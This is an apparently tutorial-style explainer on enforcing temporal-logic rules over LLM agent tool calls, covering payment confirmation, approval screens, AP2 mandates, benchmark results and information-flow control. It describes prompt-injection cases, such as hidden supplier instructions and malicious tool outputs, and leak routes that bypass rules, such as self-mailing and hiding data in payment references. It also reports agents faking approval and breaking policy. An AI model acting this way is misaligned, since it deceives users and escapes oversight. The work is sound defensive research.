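A rule that matches the invoice, the amount and the payee can still accept a payment that the user never really approved. A typical confirmation rule, from a benchmark called τ-bench in which agents serve the customers of a shop and an airline, requires the agent to list the details and obtain an explicit yes before it changes an order or booking. A human employee would also understand that the customer can change their mind and that one yes doesn't permit the same charge twice, but a formula has to include each of these conditions.

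### Five conditions, added one at a time

This section starts with the past-time form of Rule A, G(pay → O yes). Each step below begins with a run that the current version of the rule wrongly accepts.

The yes has to come from the user. If the model decides when to call a tool such as `action_confirmed`, which *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* used to record approvals, it can misread a reply or never ask at all, and this run still passes:

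action_confirmed, pay

Let user_yes be true only when the harness receives the approval directly from the user. The yes at e2 in the running example qualifies, because `ask_user` returns the user's own answer. The rule becomes:

G(pay → O user_yes)

To check for human confirmation, the harness should search only the user's own messages. ContrAgent (Xiao et al.) has one predicate, `Said`, that searches the model's output and another, `In`, that searches its input. The model could satisfy `Said` by claiming that the user agreed. `In` is better, but if the input also contains web pages or files, the word "yes" in any of them could count as approval for a payment.

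The user also has to approve the payment that the agent actually makes. Here the agent pays the wrong company:

user_yes(17, 400, Acme), pay(17, 400, Apex)

Let t stand for all the terms together, namely the invoice, the amount and the payee:

∀t G(pay(t) → O user_yes(t))

In the running example, the model writes the question, so the harness would have to extract the terms from a sentence. It is safer for the harness to hold the payment call, show the user its arguments and ask about those. The approval screen in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) likewise takes the tool, file and recipient from a trusted record instead of the agent's description, and the system checks again if the arguments change after the review.

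The arguments can stay the same while the thing they refer to changes. Suppose invoice 17 is for a printer, and after the user approves it, the agent swaps the printer for a worse model at the same price:

user_yes(t), edit(17), pay(t)

Let changed(t) be true when an event alters the invoice or the payee's details, such as a bank account. The earlier rule that an edit cancels an approval then becomes:

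∀t G(pay(t) → (¬changed(t) S user_yes(t)))

This catches only changes that appear in the trace. If a colleague edits the invoice in another program, the harness can detect the change by storing a hash of the invoice (a short code calculated from its contents) when the user approves it and comparing that hash with a new one at payment.

One approval should serve one payment, but the last formula accepts two:

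user_yes(t), pay(t), pay(t)

The earlier rule that asked for a new yes before each payment supplies the missing condition:

∀t G(pay(t) → Y((¬changed(t) ∧ ¬pay(t)) S user_yes(t)))

The operator Y moves the check to the event before the payment. Without it, the payment under review would itself violate the condition, so the rule would refuse every payment. If the user wants to approve two identical payments in advance, the harness can give each request its own number and include that number in t.

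Finally, the approval must still be valid. Both of these runs pass so far:

user_yes(t), withdrawn(t), pay(t)

user_yes(t) on Monday, pay(t) on Friday

Withdrawal works like a change to the terms. For expiry, let O≤24h φ mean that φ held at some event within the last 24 hours. The full formula is:

∀t G(pay(t) → (O≤24h user_yes(t) ∧ Y((¬changed(t) ∧ ¬pay(t) ∧ ¬withdrawn(t)) S user_yes(t))))

Whenever the agent proposes a payment, the user must have approved that invoice, amount and payee within the last 24 hours. Since the latest such approval, the record must contain no change to the terms, no withdrawal of the approval and no earlier payment on the same terms.

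It would be tempting to put the time limit on S instead, but Y would then measure the approval's age at the wrong moment. Suppose the user approves at 9:00 on Monday, the agent reads a file at 9:05, and it pays on Friday with no events in between. At the event before the payment, the approval is five minutes old, so the payment would pass. (Splitting the condition in two is safe. If both parts hold, the most recent approval satisfies both.)

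The formula assumes a clear order between approval and payment, but there is none if the agent issues both calls in parallel. It also ignores approvals given in an earlier session or to a parent agent.

### Turning a reply into an event

When the agent asks for confirmation in ordinary conversation, the system needs a test for whether the reply counts as user_yes(t). For example, the agent might ask "Pay invoice 17, 400 euros, to Acme?" and the harness might search the reply for the letters "yes", ignoring case.

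| Reply | Contains "yes" | What the user agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | yes | the payment |
| "Go ahead" | no | the payment |
| "No, I paid it yesterday" | yes | nothing |
| "Yes, but check the price first" | yes | the payment, if the price is right |
| "Sure, but check the price first" | no | the payment, if the price is right |

Matching whole words fixes the third reply, and a language model would probably also handle "go ahead". The last two replies are harder because neither a yes event nor its absence records what the user meant. If the harness records user_yes(t), the record omits the user's condition, and the agent may pay without checking anything.

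A practical policy is not to count a conditional yes as confirmation. If the condition is about price, the agent checks the price, reports the result and asks again, which adds one question. The harness could instead record a conditional approval and require a successful price check after it. This is less practical because users can attach any condition they like ("if it arrives by Friday", "unless Anna has already paid"), and each would need its own proposition.

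Approve and refuse buttons remove the ambiguity, but they also prevent the user from adding a condition. Someone who wants to say "sure, but check the price first" has to either approve the action without the check or refuse it. A third button, "not yet", with space for a comment, would let them state the condition before deciding.

The harness should require clearer evidence to record an approval than to record a withdrawal. If it wrongly treats "hold on a second" as a withdrawal, the agent has to ask again, but if it misses a real withdrawal, the payment goes out. If it records an approval that the person didn't give, the full formula limits the damage to a single payment on fixed terms within 24 hours.

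### What a yes leaves open

A run can satisfy the full formula even if the user approved the payment without reading the request. τ-bench can't measure this because a language model plays the customer.

Hossain and colleagues tested it with 80 volunteers. Each made 12 decisions about requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's original instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an external auditor to receive only summary totals, but hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent fill `report.csv` with the individual invoice rows. The agent then asks for approval to send the auditor that file, and the tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine.

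The researchers gave each group of 20 people a different approval screen:

| The screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| a short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| the exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| the user's instructions and a log of earlier events as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
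| the same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The second row is closest to the event user_yes(t), in which the harness shows the user the terms of the call. In that row, people still approved more than 40% of unsafe requests. The full formula would accept all of these approvals, because the users had said yes to those exact terms.

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. It is uncertain whether the final rearrangement helped. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the plain log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis. The study may also overstate how well every screen works, because half of its requests were unsafe and few people would stay as alert if only one in a thousand were.

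A request can also be accurate but tell the user very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that work with users' files, examined 290 reports and found that uninformative prompts played a part in 31. One example is a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. In terms of the formula, the user has approved t without being able to see what t does.

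The model can also mislead the user before the request appears, for instance by saying that Acme has changed its bank account. Hossain and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2026), who found that people rarely notice when a compromised agent deceives them. No condition on the order of events can rule out this deception, because a misleading explanation and an honest one produce the same trace of tool calls.

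### Approvals that carry their own content

So far, the only evidence of what the user approved has come from the harness. A shop or bank that receives a payment request from someone else's agent can't inspect that harness. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give shops and banks evidence they can check. Its central idea is the mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user authorised. IBM's *AI gets a wallet* describes the protocol's first form, in which an "intent mandate" recorded the shopper's request and a "cart mandate" recorded the exact item and price.

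Version 0.2 followed in April 2026. Google announced in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was giving the protocol to the alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. A working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa will develop the payment specifications, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026).

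The current version has a checkout mandate for what the user buys and a payment mandate for how they pay. When the user is present, a purchase works roughly as follows:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a description of it.
2. The agent prepares the two mandates, each containing a hash of the signed description.
3. A "trusted surface" shows the content to the user, obtains their consent and creates the signed mandates.
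4. The payment provider and the merchant check the mandates before the payment goes ahead.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker and forbids the trusted surface from using a language model. This division between agent and trusted surface is the same as the one between `user_yes` and `action_confirmed`.

The user can also leave the agent to shop alone. In that case they sign "open" mandates that set limits, such as permitted merchants, items and a budget, and the agent later signs the specific purchase with its own key. The two modes meet the conditions to different degrees:

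| Condition | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| The user gave the approval | yes, through the trusted surface | yes for the limits, but the agent approves the purchase |
| It covers these terms | yes, the exact cart | only within the limits |
| The terms have not changed | yes, the merchant compares the mandate with the current cart | yes, from the time the agent signs |
| One approval serves one payment | yes, if the parties that check the mandate reject a second use | partly |
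| The approval has not expired | only if the checkout mandate has an expiry time, which is optional | recommended, as short as the task allows |
| The user has not withdrawn it | no procedure in the main specification | no procedure in the main specification |

The entry is "partly" because AP2's limit on reusing a mandate may not be enforced. When the user is absent, AP2 forbids the agent from using the same open mandate for another purchase until it has a receipt rejecting the previous one. The agent is untrusted under the protocol, so another party has to enforce this rule. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* says that payment providers "MAY" reject overlapping mandates, which in technical standards means that they don't have to. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of version 0.2, treats single use as a requirement on the parties that check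 the mandates. Under that reading, an open mandate can cover several purchases only if its limits allow repetition and the running total stays within budget.

Signatures protect the mandate's content from later changes, but they can't show that it was what the user wanted. Aviv and colleagues point out that product listings, tool results and messages from other agents all shape the purchase before anyone signs the mandate. If false information leads the agent to the wrong printer, the trusted surface will display that printer accurately, and if the user approves it, the signature will prove only that they approved it.

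### How often to ask

Each confirmation is another chance to catch a mistake, but it also takes time. The median decision on the last screen in Hossain and colleagues' study took 33 seconds, and at that rate 200 requests would take almost two hours. Many people stop considering each request well before that. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports, and in 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically. Some had switched on a mode that allows everything because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

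*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadline pressure rather than trust. A tool that learns from past approvals could treat that fatigue as a preference. Coding tools such as Copilot CLI and Codex let users approve either a single action or a broader permission for the session. Session-wide approval reduces the number of prompts by dropping two of the five conditions, since it covers any terms and any number of uses.

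The case for fewer confirmation requests depends on people paying more attention to those that remain. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides some evidence against this. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved actions one by one, another saw only the actions a model flagged, and the third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four categories.

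| Group | Average prompts per person | Out-of-task actions approved when asked | Out-of-task actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| approves every action | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| sees flagged actions only | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The group with the most prompts approved the smallest share of out-of-task actions. In the second group, the model flagged all seven out-of-task actions and removed eight unnecessary prompts, but people did not refuse more as a result. In the third group, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves.

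These results don't show that fatigue is harmless. Eighteen prompts in a session of about 11 minutes are far fewer than a programmer may face in a day, and no participant's real money or messages were at risk. Yan recruited some participants for the third group only, so the assignment was not fully random. Still, the study suggests that showing fewer prompts can't replace making each one easier to judge.

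An owner who wants fewer prompts can limit confirmation to larger sums. If C(t) stands for everything after the arrow in the full formula, the rule might be:

∀t G((pay(t) ∧ unconfirmed_total > 50) → C(t))

Here, unconfirmed_total is the proposed payment plus everything the agent has already paid without asking the user, so the agent can't avoid confirmation by splitting a large payment into small ones. AP2 also reduces prompts by letting the agent buy within the user's limits when the user is absent. But according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a merchant that can't tell whether a purchase is within those limits can return an error that brings the user back to approve it.

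## What have experiments with temporal rules on agents shown?

Most experiments with temporal rules use simulated customer service, where a written policy already states what the agent must do. They measure how often agents break the rules when nothing enforces them, and how many tasks agents still complete when a harness enforces the rules.

### Agent-C with ordinary and hostile customers

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which has 115 tasks for a retail agent and 50 for an airline agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. The researchers also added 17 adversarial tasks per domain in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as details of another person's order.

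Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule. Harm is the share of adversarial tasks in which the agent broke the policy and did what the customer wanted.

Overall conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The starting figures match an average over all the tasks, which hides how differently the agents did with ordinary and adversarial customers:

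| Model and domain | Conformance without Agent-C, ordinary tasks | Conformance without Agent-C, adversarial tasks | Harm without Agent-C | Utility without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 47.1% | 11.8% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 70.6% | 3.9% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 78.4% | 2.0% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

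With Agent-C, conformance was 100% and harm was zero in every row. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the shop's rules in only 7% of ordinary tasks but in 13 of the 17 adversarial ones. (With so few adversarial tasks, each one moves the score by about six points.)

A completed task counts toward utility only if the agent broke no rule, so utility can rise without the agents completing more tasks, if they do the same tasks in a permitted way. This could account for the whole gain in every row, since the gain is always smaller than the share of ordinary tasks in which the unguarded agent broke a rule. The paper's abstract gives higher overall utility figures, 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, but averaging the rows above, weighted by number of tasks, doesn't reproduce them.

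The researchers compared Agent-C with two other safeguards, but only on open-weight models. AgentSpec applies hand-written rules that consist of a trigger, a condition and a response. DynaGuard has a second language model judge each call against the policy in English. With Qwen3-32B on the ordinary shop tasks, the results were:

| Safeguard | Conformance | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| none | 37.7% | 25.5% |
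| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

On the airline tasks, AgentSpec had slightly higher utility than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%). The same researchers wrote the rules for both systems, so part of the difference may come from how well they translated the policy into each language.

Utility also depends on what happens after a refusal. With Qwen3-8B on the shop tasks, utility was 42.1% when Agent-C returned to the point where the model chose the tool, and 36.5% when it prompted the model again from the start. Conformance was 100% in both cases.

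### Why Agent-C scores 100%

Agent-C's perfect score is expected because its design guarantees compliance in every run that finishes normally. A lower score among those runs would have revealed a bug in the program or a false assumption in the proof. It is more informative that the agents could still do much of their work under these restrictions.

Conformance measures whether an agent follows the rules as written, not whether the rules are right. For example, a refund to a stranger's gift card would conform to Agent-C's refund condition. Conversely, a rule can be too strict. If it accepts only an email lookup as authentication, an unguarded agent that correctly identifies a customer in another way violates the rule, which makes the safeguard look more useful than it is.

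In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the shop's rules from the English policy. With Qwen3-8B, the generated rules gave the same results as the hand-written ones, with 100% conformance and 42.1% utility. The equal utility is some evidence that the generated rules did not block useful work, but the equal conformance is little evidence that the rules were correct, since Agent-C would enforce a bad set of rules just as reliably.

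### ContrAgent on written procedures

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench with rules that a language model helped write and people reviewed. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent's code derives from that company's runtime.

SOPBench covers seven kinds of customer service, including a bank, a hotel and a library. In some tasks the written procedure permits what the customer wants, and in others it forbids it. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completes, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks in which the forbidden action doesn't happen. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 40 tasks per domain, the averages were:

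| Setting | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agent doesn't see the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| the procedure is in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| a second model judges every call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent enforces the procedure | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

ContrAgent increased safety from 32% to 98% when compared with an agent that was not given the procedure, but by only four points when compared with an agent that had the procedure in its prompt. Compared with the prompted agent, ContrAgent improved success more than safety, because the prompted agent refused many requests that the procedure allowed.

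Prompting worked better for short procedures. On tasks with one or two constraints, prompting and ContrAgent both reached 100% safety, but the prompted agent completed 87% of the permitted tasks, compared with 78% for the agent under ContrAgent. With ten or more constraints, the prompted agent's success rate fell to 18%, while ContrAgent's was 100%.

With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the safety gap between prompting and ContrAgent widened. Safety fell to 45% with prompting but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. But ContrAgent can't make a model more capable, and task success under it dropped from 90% with the stronger model to 68% with the weaker one. On the healthcare tasks, even the stronger model sometimes gave up after ContrAgent's refusal, when it could have tried again.

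The same rules did less well on recorded runs from 23 models. ContrAgent detected between 54.7% and 100% of each model's unsafe runs. Only GPT-5 and o1 reached 100%, and they had just 14 and 3 unsafe runs in the sample. False alarms were rare. ContrAgent flagged fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the models and at most 4.5% for the others.

Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest detection rate, 54.7%, but reached 98% safety in the live test. Safety also counts forbidden tasks in which the agent never attempts anything wrong, which explains only part of the gap. If 32% of forbidden tasks are safe without help and ContrAgent stops 54.7% of the remaining violations, safety should be about 69%, not 98%. One possible explanation is that the recorded agents had seen the procedure and so avoided the obvious violations, leaving those that were harder to detect.

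SOPBench also provides less evidence about the order of tool calls than its name suggests. Depending on the model, 74% to 100% of the violations that ContrAgent detected concerned values and thresholds, such as an amount above a limit. A filter with no memory of earlier calls can often catch these violations too.

Xiao and colleagues derived the rules for R-Judge, the collection of 571 agent records, from the benchmark's own list of risk types. ContrAgent reached an F1 score of 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o as a judge and about 89% for people. When it flagged a record as unsafe, it was right 97% of the time. AgentAuditor, which gives a language-model judge access to examples from earlier cases, scored higher than ContrAgent. Rules drawn from R-Judge's risk types could do worse on risks that the list leaves out.

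### Correct outcomes and broken procedures

τ²-bench normally scores an agent by the final state of the database, so an agent can pass while breaking the policy on the way. Xiao and colleagues applied their 37 rules to 4,464 recorded runs, in which four models had attempted each task four times. They compared the share of tasks with the right outcome in all four attempts with the share that also had no violation in any of them.

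| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 59.6% → 0% | 36.0% → 0% | 25.4% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7, without the rule on mixed turns | 59.6% → 59% | 36.0% → 26% | 25.4% → 19% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% → 46.5% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 19.3% → 12.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38.6% → 13.2% | 26.0% → 14.0% | 17.5% → 2.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.6% → 41.2% | 38.0% → 30.0% | 26.3% → 12.3% |

By this measure, Claude 3.7 completed no task reliably, mostly because of one rule. All three policies forbid the agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, and Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97% to 99% of the runs with a correct outcome. Without the rule, the gap almost disappears in retail, and about three quarters of the reliably correct tasks in the other two domains are also free of violations.

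The policy does contain the rule, so these are real violations. But a customer would probably care more that, in telecom, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of its otherwise successful runs. Both failures count the same in a score that requires zero violations. A report on compliance should therefore list violations by rule, as Xiao and colleagues also did.

### AgentLTL and the cost of intervening

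Elkoussy and Perez generated tasks from 12 templates, such as processing every item in a list or choosing between two branches. The tools do simple arithmetic and have uninformative names such as `tool_a`. A program solves each task, and its solution determines the rules about which tools to call, with which arguments, how often and in what order. The compliance score is the weighted share of these rules that a run satisfies.

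Seven models made 360 runs each in three settings. In the first, AgentLTL only scored the finished run. The other two were "block and warn", which lets the model override a refusal, and "soft block", which here ended the run after three violations of the same rule. The table gives the results in that order:

| Model | Compliance: score only / warn / soft block | Correct answers: score only / warn / soft block |
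|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 61.7 / 71.7 / 62.3% | 32.5 / 30.0 / 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.9 / 96.1 / 87.7% | 50.8 / 91.1 / 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87.4 / 82.9 / 79.9% | 43.3 / 40.3 / 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.6 / 86.7 / 53.0% | 55.6 / 78.6 / 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.9 / 89.6 / 93.7% | 98.9 / 84.2 / 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.5 / 82.3 / 73.9% | 94.4 / 71.1 / 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.1 / 89.1 / 72.4% | 82.8 / 76.7 / 59.7% |

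The block-and-warn setting raised compliance in five of the seven models, but the share of correct answers fell in five. The average share of correct answers still rose by about two points, because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. Elkoussy and Perez write that this setting helps most models on both measures, but their figures don't support that claim.

The paper also reports that soft block gave the worst compliance in four models, but the table shows this for only three (Qwen3-Next-80B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6). Soft block lowered the share of correct answers in all seven models, as one would expect if runs end before the agent can recover.

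After a warning about order, models rarely used the override, repeating the identical call only about 1% of the time. The gains may partly reflect the source of the rules, though. Each rule came from a correct solution to the same task, so a refusal also gave the model a hint about that solution. In real use, an agent's harness has no such solution to derive rules from.

Every model scored lowest on global order, which requires calling the tools in the same sequence as the program's solution. Pass rates ranged from 11.1% for Gemma-4-26B to 68.6% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Elkoussy and Perez attribute many of the failures to shortcuts, such as making calls in parallel that should have been made one after another.

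The check is also very strict, since one missing or misplaced call fails it. In one template, the agent calls one tool for each even number in a list and another for each odd number, then adds up the results. If it handles all the even numbers first, it gets the same sum but can fail the check. This may help explain why DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave correct answers 94.4% of the time but passed the order check only 15.3% of the time. Owners writing rules for a real procedure should require only the parts of the order that matter.

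### Training a model on the rules

Elkoussy and Perez also used the compliance score to train Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, by reinforcement learning on 300 short tasks. Compliance made up half of the reward. The correctness of the answer and the similarity of the trace to the program's solution each made up a quarter.

The training data excluded two patterns: a loop that stops at a target and a sequence of branching decisions. On 39 tasks with these patterns, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and compliance from 62.8% to 80.3%. On another 39 tasks, which had familiar patterns but new tool names, correct answers rose from 23.1% to 61.5%, so the model had evidently learned more than the tool names.

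The held-out tasks were only partly new, because other training tasks also contained loops and branches. On the one benchmark template that had no counterpart in training, correct answers rose from 13.3% to 46.7%. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 14.3% on tasks with nested loops, though there were only seven of them. Because the reward combined three measures, the improvement can't be credited to the temporal rules alone. Isolating their effect would require training the same model without the compliance score and comparing the results.

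### Temporal rules as tests

Temporal rules can be used to grade agents as well as to block their actions. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* presents RAS-Eval, which uses them to grade agents under attack. It has 200 ordinary tasks and 800 attack tasks, which place malicious instructions or code in tool outputs, tool descriptions, tools and "skills" (packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load). The agents ran in eight harnesses and still behaved insecurely in some runs with strong defences in place.

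RAS-Eval's formulas can refer to the agent's environment as well as its calls, for example to whether a given file exists after each step. An existing model checker, nuXmv, evaluates the formulas on the recorded run. nuXmv works with infinite traces, so RAS-Eval ends each run with a state that repeats forever.

The model checker always gives the same verdict on the same record, while a language-model judge may not. But language-model agents generated the tasks, as well as the specifications for the ordinary tasks, and if a specification is wrong, the checker will give the same wrong verdict every time.

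*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) uses temporal rules as regression tests, which developers run again after changing a model or a prompt. The system under test was a tutorial example from Google with a weather agent that passes greetings and farewells to two other agents. One of its three rules says that after a transfer to the greeting agent, the next call must say hello and the one after that must transfer control back:

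G(to_greeting → X(say_hello ∧ X to_weather))

Ten runs of a two-line conversation produced no violation when all three agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the greeting and farewell agents used the much smaller Llama 3.2 instead, some of the ten runs broke a rule. This shows that the method can detect a bad change of model, but ten runs are too few to estimate how often either model fails. An agent that breaks a rule in one run out of five would still complete ten runs without a violation about 11% of the time. The conversation also contains no request for a farewell, so the farewell rule may have held only because nothing triggered it.

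### Comparing the results

Enforcing the rules affected the agents' work differently across systems. With Agent-C, utility rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 and at least doubled for the open-weight models. With ContrAgent, success hardly changed, and with AgentLTL, most models gave fewer correct answers. These results use different measures, but the rules also differ in how much they restrict the agent. A shop's policy forbids certain steps and leaves the agent many other ways to finish the task. AgentLTL's rules prescribe almost the whole path, so after a mistake the agent may have no compliant way left to reach the answer.

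The studies also differ in how well they can reveal missed violations. SOPBench and R-Judge have their own labels for unsafe runs, so wrongly accepting a run lowers ContrAgent's score. The 37 rules for τ²-bench don't cover the whole policy, so a run with no recorded violation may still have broken the policy. Agent-C can query the database, but its conformance score also misses violations of any part of the policy that nobody wrote as a rule.

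Recorded runs make it easy to test one set of rules on many models, but they can't show how an agent would respond to a refusal. This limitation applies to the results for the 23 models on SOPBench and to ContrAgent's replay of prompt-injection attacks. In AgentLTL's live runs, responses varied widely, even between two models from the same developer. Under block and warn, correct answers rose by 23 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and fell by 23 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

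Synthetic tools have a different limitation. AgentLTL's arithmetic functions never fail and change nothing outside the run, so stopping halfway leads at worst to a wrong answer. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that ending a real transaction partway through could leave a system in an inconsistent state. For instance, if a harness stops an agent after it cancels a customer's old flight but before it books the new one, the customer has no flight.

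## Does forbidding a send after a secret has been read prevent a leak?

Rule B, G(read_secret → G ¬send_external), is meant to keep the salary file inside the company. It restricts the order of two calls, but whether a leak occurs depends on what an outgoing message reveals.

Information flows from an input to an output if the output depends on that input, regardless of the order of events. Noninterference is the requirement that changing a secret changes nothing an outsider can see. The office agent doesn't leak the numbers in the salary file if everyone outside the company receives the same things in any two runs with the same request and the same random choices but different salary numbers.

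Rule B and noninterference can disagree in both directions:

| What happens | Rule B | Does salary data leak? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the salary file, then emails Acme a receipt that it would have sent whatever the file contained | violated | no |
| The user's request mentions Ana's salary, and the agent repeats it in an email to Acme | satisfied | yes |
| The agent reads the file, then searches the web for "is 92,000 euros normal for Ana Ruiz, accountant?" | satisfied | yes, to the search company |
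| The agent copies the file into a shared folder, and another agent emails the copy to Acme | satisfied by each agent's trace | yes |

### When Rule B is enough

If a harness enforces Rule B, it guarantees noninterference under three conditions:

- The agent's context, meaning all the text its model can read, contains no secret at the start.
- Secrets enter the context only through calls that make read_secret true.
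- Information leaves only through calls that make send_external true.

If two runs differ only in the secret, an outsider sees the same messages in both. Until the agent first reads the secret, the model receives the same text in both runs, so it makes the same calls, sends the same messages and reads the secret at the same point. After that, neither run sends anything outside.

Each leak in the table breaks one of these conditions. When the user's request contains Ana's salary, the context isn't clean at the start. The harness can fix this by treating the start of the run as a read, but the agent then can't send any external email at all. (Secrets that an agent remembers from an earlier session cause the same problem.)

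The shared folder breaks the condition on reads. The second agent opens a file that nobody has marked as secret, so read_secret stays false in its trace. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can happen through a mailbox. One tool may send private data, and another returns sent messages as public data, so an agent can turn private data into public data by sending itself a message and reading it back. To prevent this, the harness has to store a secrecy label with the data.

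The web search breaks the condition on sends, because the search company receives the query. The harness could count every call to an outside server as an external send, but then the agent couldn't search the web after reading the salaries. The payment at e3 could also leak data, because the agent has already read the file and could hide a number in the payment reference, which Acme receives. If payments counted as external sends, Rule B would forbid e3 as well as e4.

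### One label for the whole context

Under the three conditions, Rule B is a simple form of information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and checks them before the data leaves. The agent's whole context has a single label, which starts as "public", becomes "secret" when the agent reads a secret, and never changes back. The harness allows an external send only while the label is "public".

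The label is "secret" exactly when O read_secret is true, so the check is the past-time form of Rule B, G(send_external → ¬O read_secret). The two labels correspond to states B0 and B1 of the rule's automaton.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) reach the same rule starting from noninterference. They write that enforcing noninterference on an agent would essentially mean forbidding any call that may write to a public place after any call that may read a secret. They consider this too restrictive and aim for a weaker guarantee.

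Labels can also record trust. When the agent reads a web page or a stranger's email, its context becomes "untrusted", and the harness then refuses consequential actions such as payments. This defends against prompt injection. Most experiments with labels on agents measure this use rather than secrecy, often with AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks on agents that do workspace, travel, banking and Slack tasks.

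On AgentDojo, a single label stopped every real attack but also blocked much of the agent's ordinary work. Without attacks, Costa and colleagues' basic GPT-4o agent completed 98.8% of banking tasks with no checks and 37.5% with them. On Slack tasks, the rate fell from 93.3% to 20%. It hardly fell on travel tasks, because many need only tools that the policy allows after the agent has read untrusted text.

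Allowing exceptions, known as declassification, can recover some of this work. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that labels an agent's whole working memory once the agent reads a sensitive record. A separate model then compares the protected records with the proposed output and approves the output only if the two are unrelated in meaning. This check should approve Acme's receipt, but it relies on a model's judgement and checks only content. If an agent sends an email with harmless text only when salaries exceed some level, the check could approve the email even though its arrival reveals that salaries are above that level.

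### Why no rule about single traces can define a leak

No formula both accepts the harmless receipt and rejects every leak, even when the secret is very simple.

Suppose the secret is whether a company has agreed to a merger. Two agents each read the answer and then email one word to a journalist. The copying agent sends the true answer, while the random agent tosses a coin to choose between "yes" and "no".

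| Secret | Email | Can the copying agent produce this trace? | Can the random agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | yes |
| no | no | yes | yes |

The random agent satisfies noninterference because changing the secret doesn't change the coin toss. The copying agent leaks the secret every time.

No rule that checks one trace at a time can define noninterference, in LTLf or in any other language. Such a rule would have to hold on every trace of a system that doesn't leak and fail on at least one trace of a system that does. The random agent doesn't leak, so all four of its traces would have to comply. The copying agent leaks, but its two traces are among those four, so the rule would wrongly classify it as safe.

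John McLean showed in the 1990s that information-flow requirements fall outside the usual theory of trace properties. In 2010, Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider used the term "hyperproperty" for a requirement on a set of traces taken together. Noninterference is one example.

Any rule about these traces that accepts the random agent must also accept the copying agent. Rule B rejects both, so it is safe here but too strict. The harmless receipt has the same problem, because the trace e1 to e4 looks the same whether the agent would always have sent that receipt or sent it because of something in the salary file.

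If the random agent's email came from a coin-tossing program that never received the secret, a harness could distinguish it from the copying agent's email by recording where the text came from as well as the calls. The two agents would then no longer share any traces.

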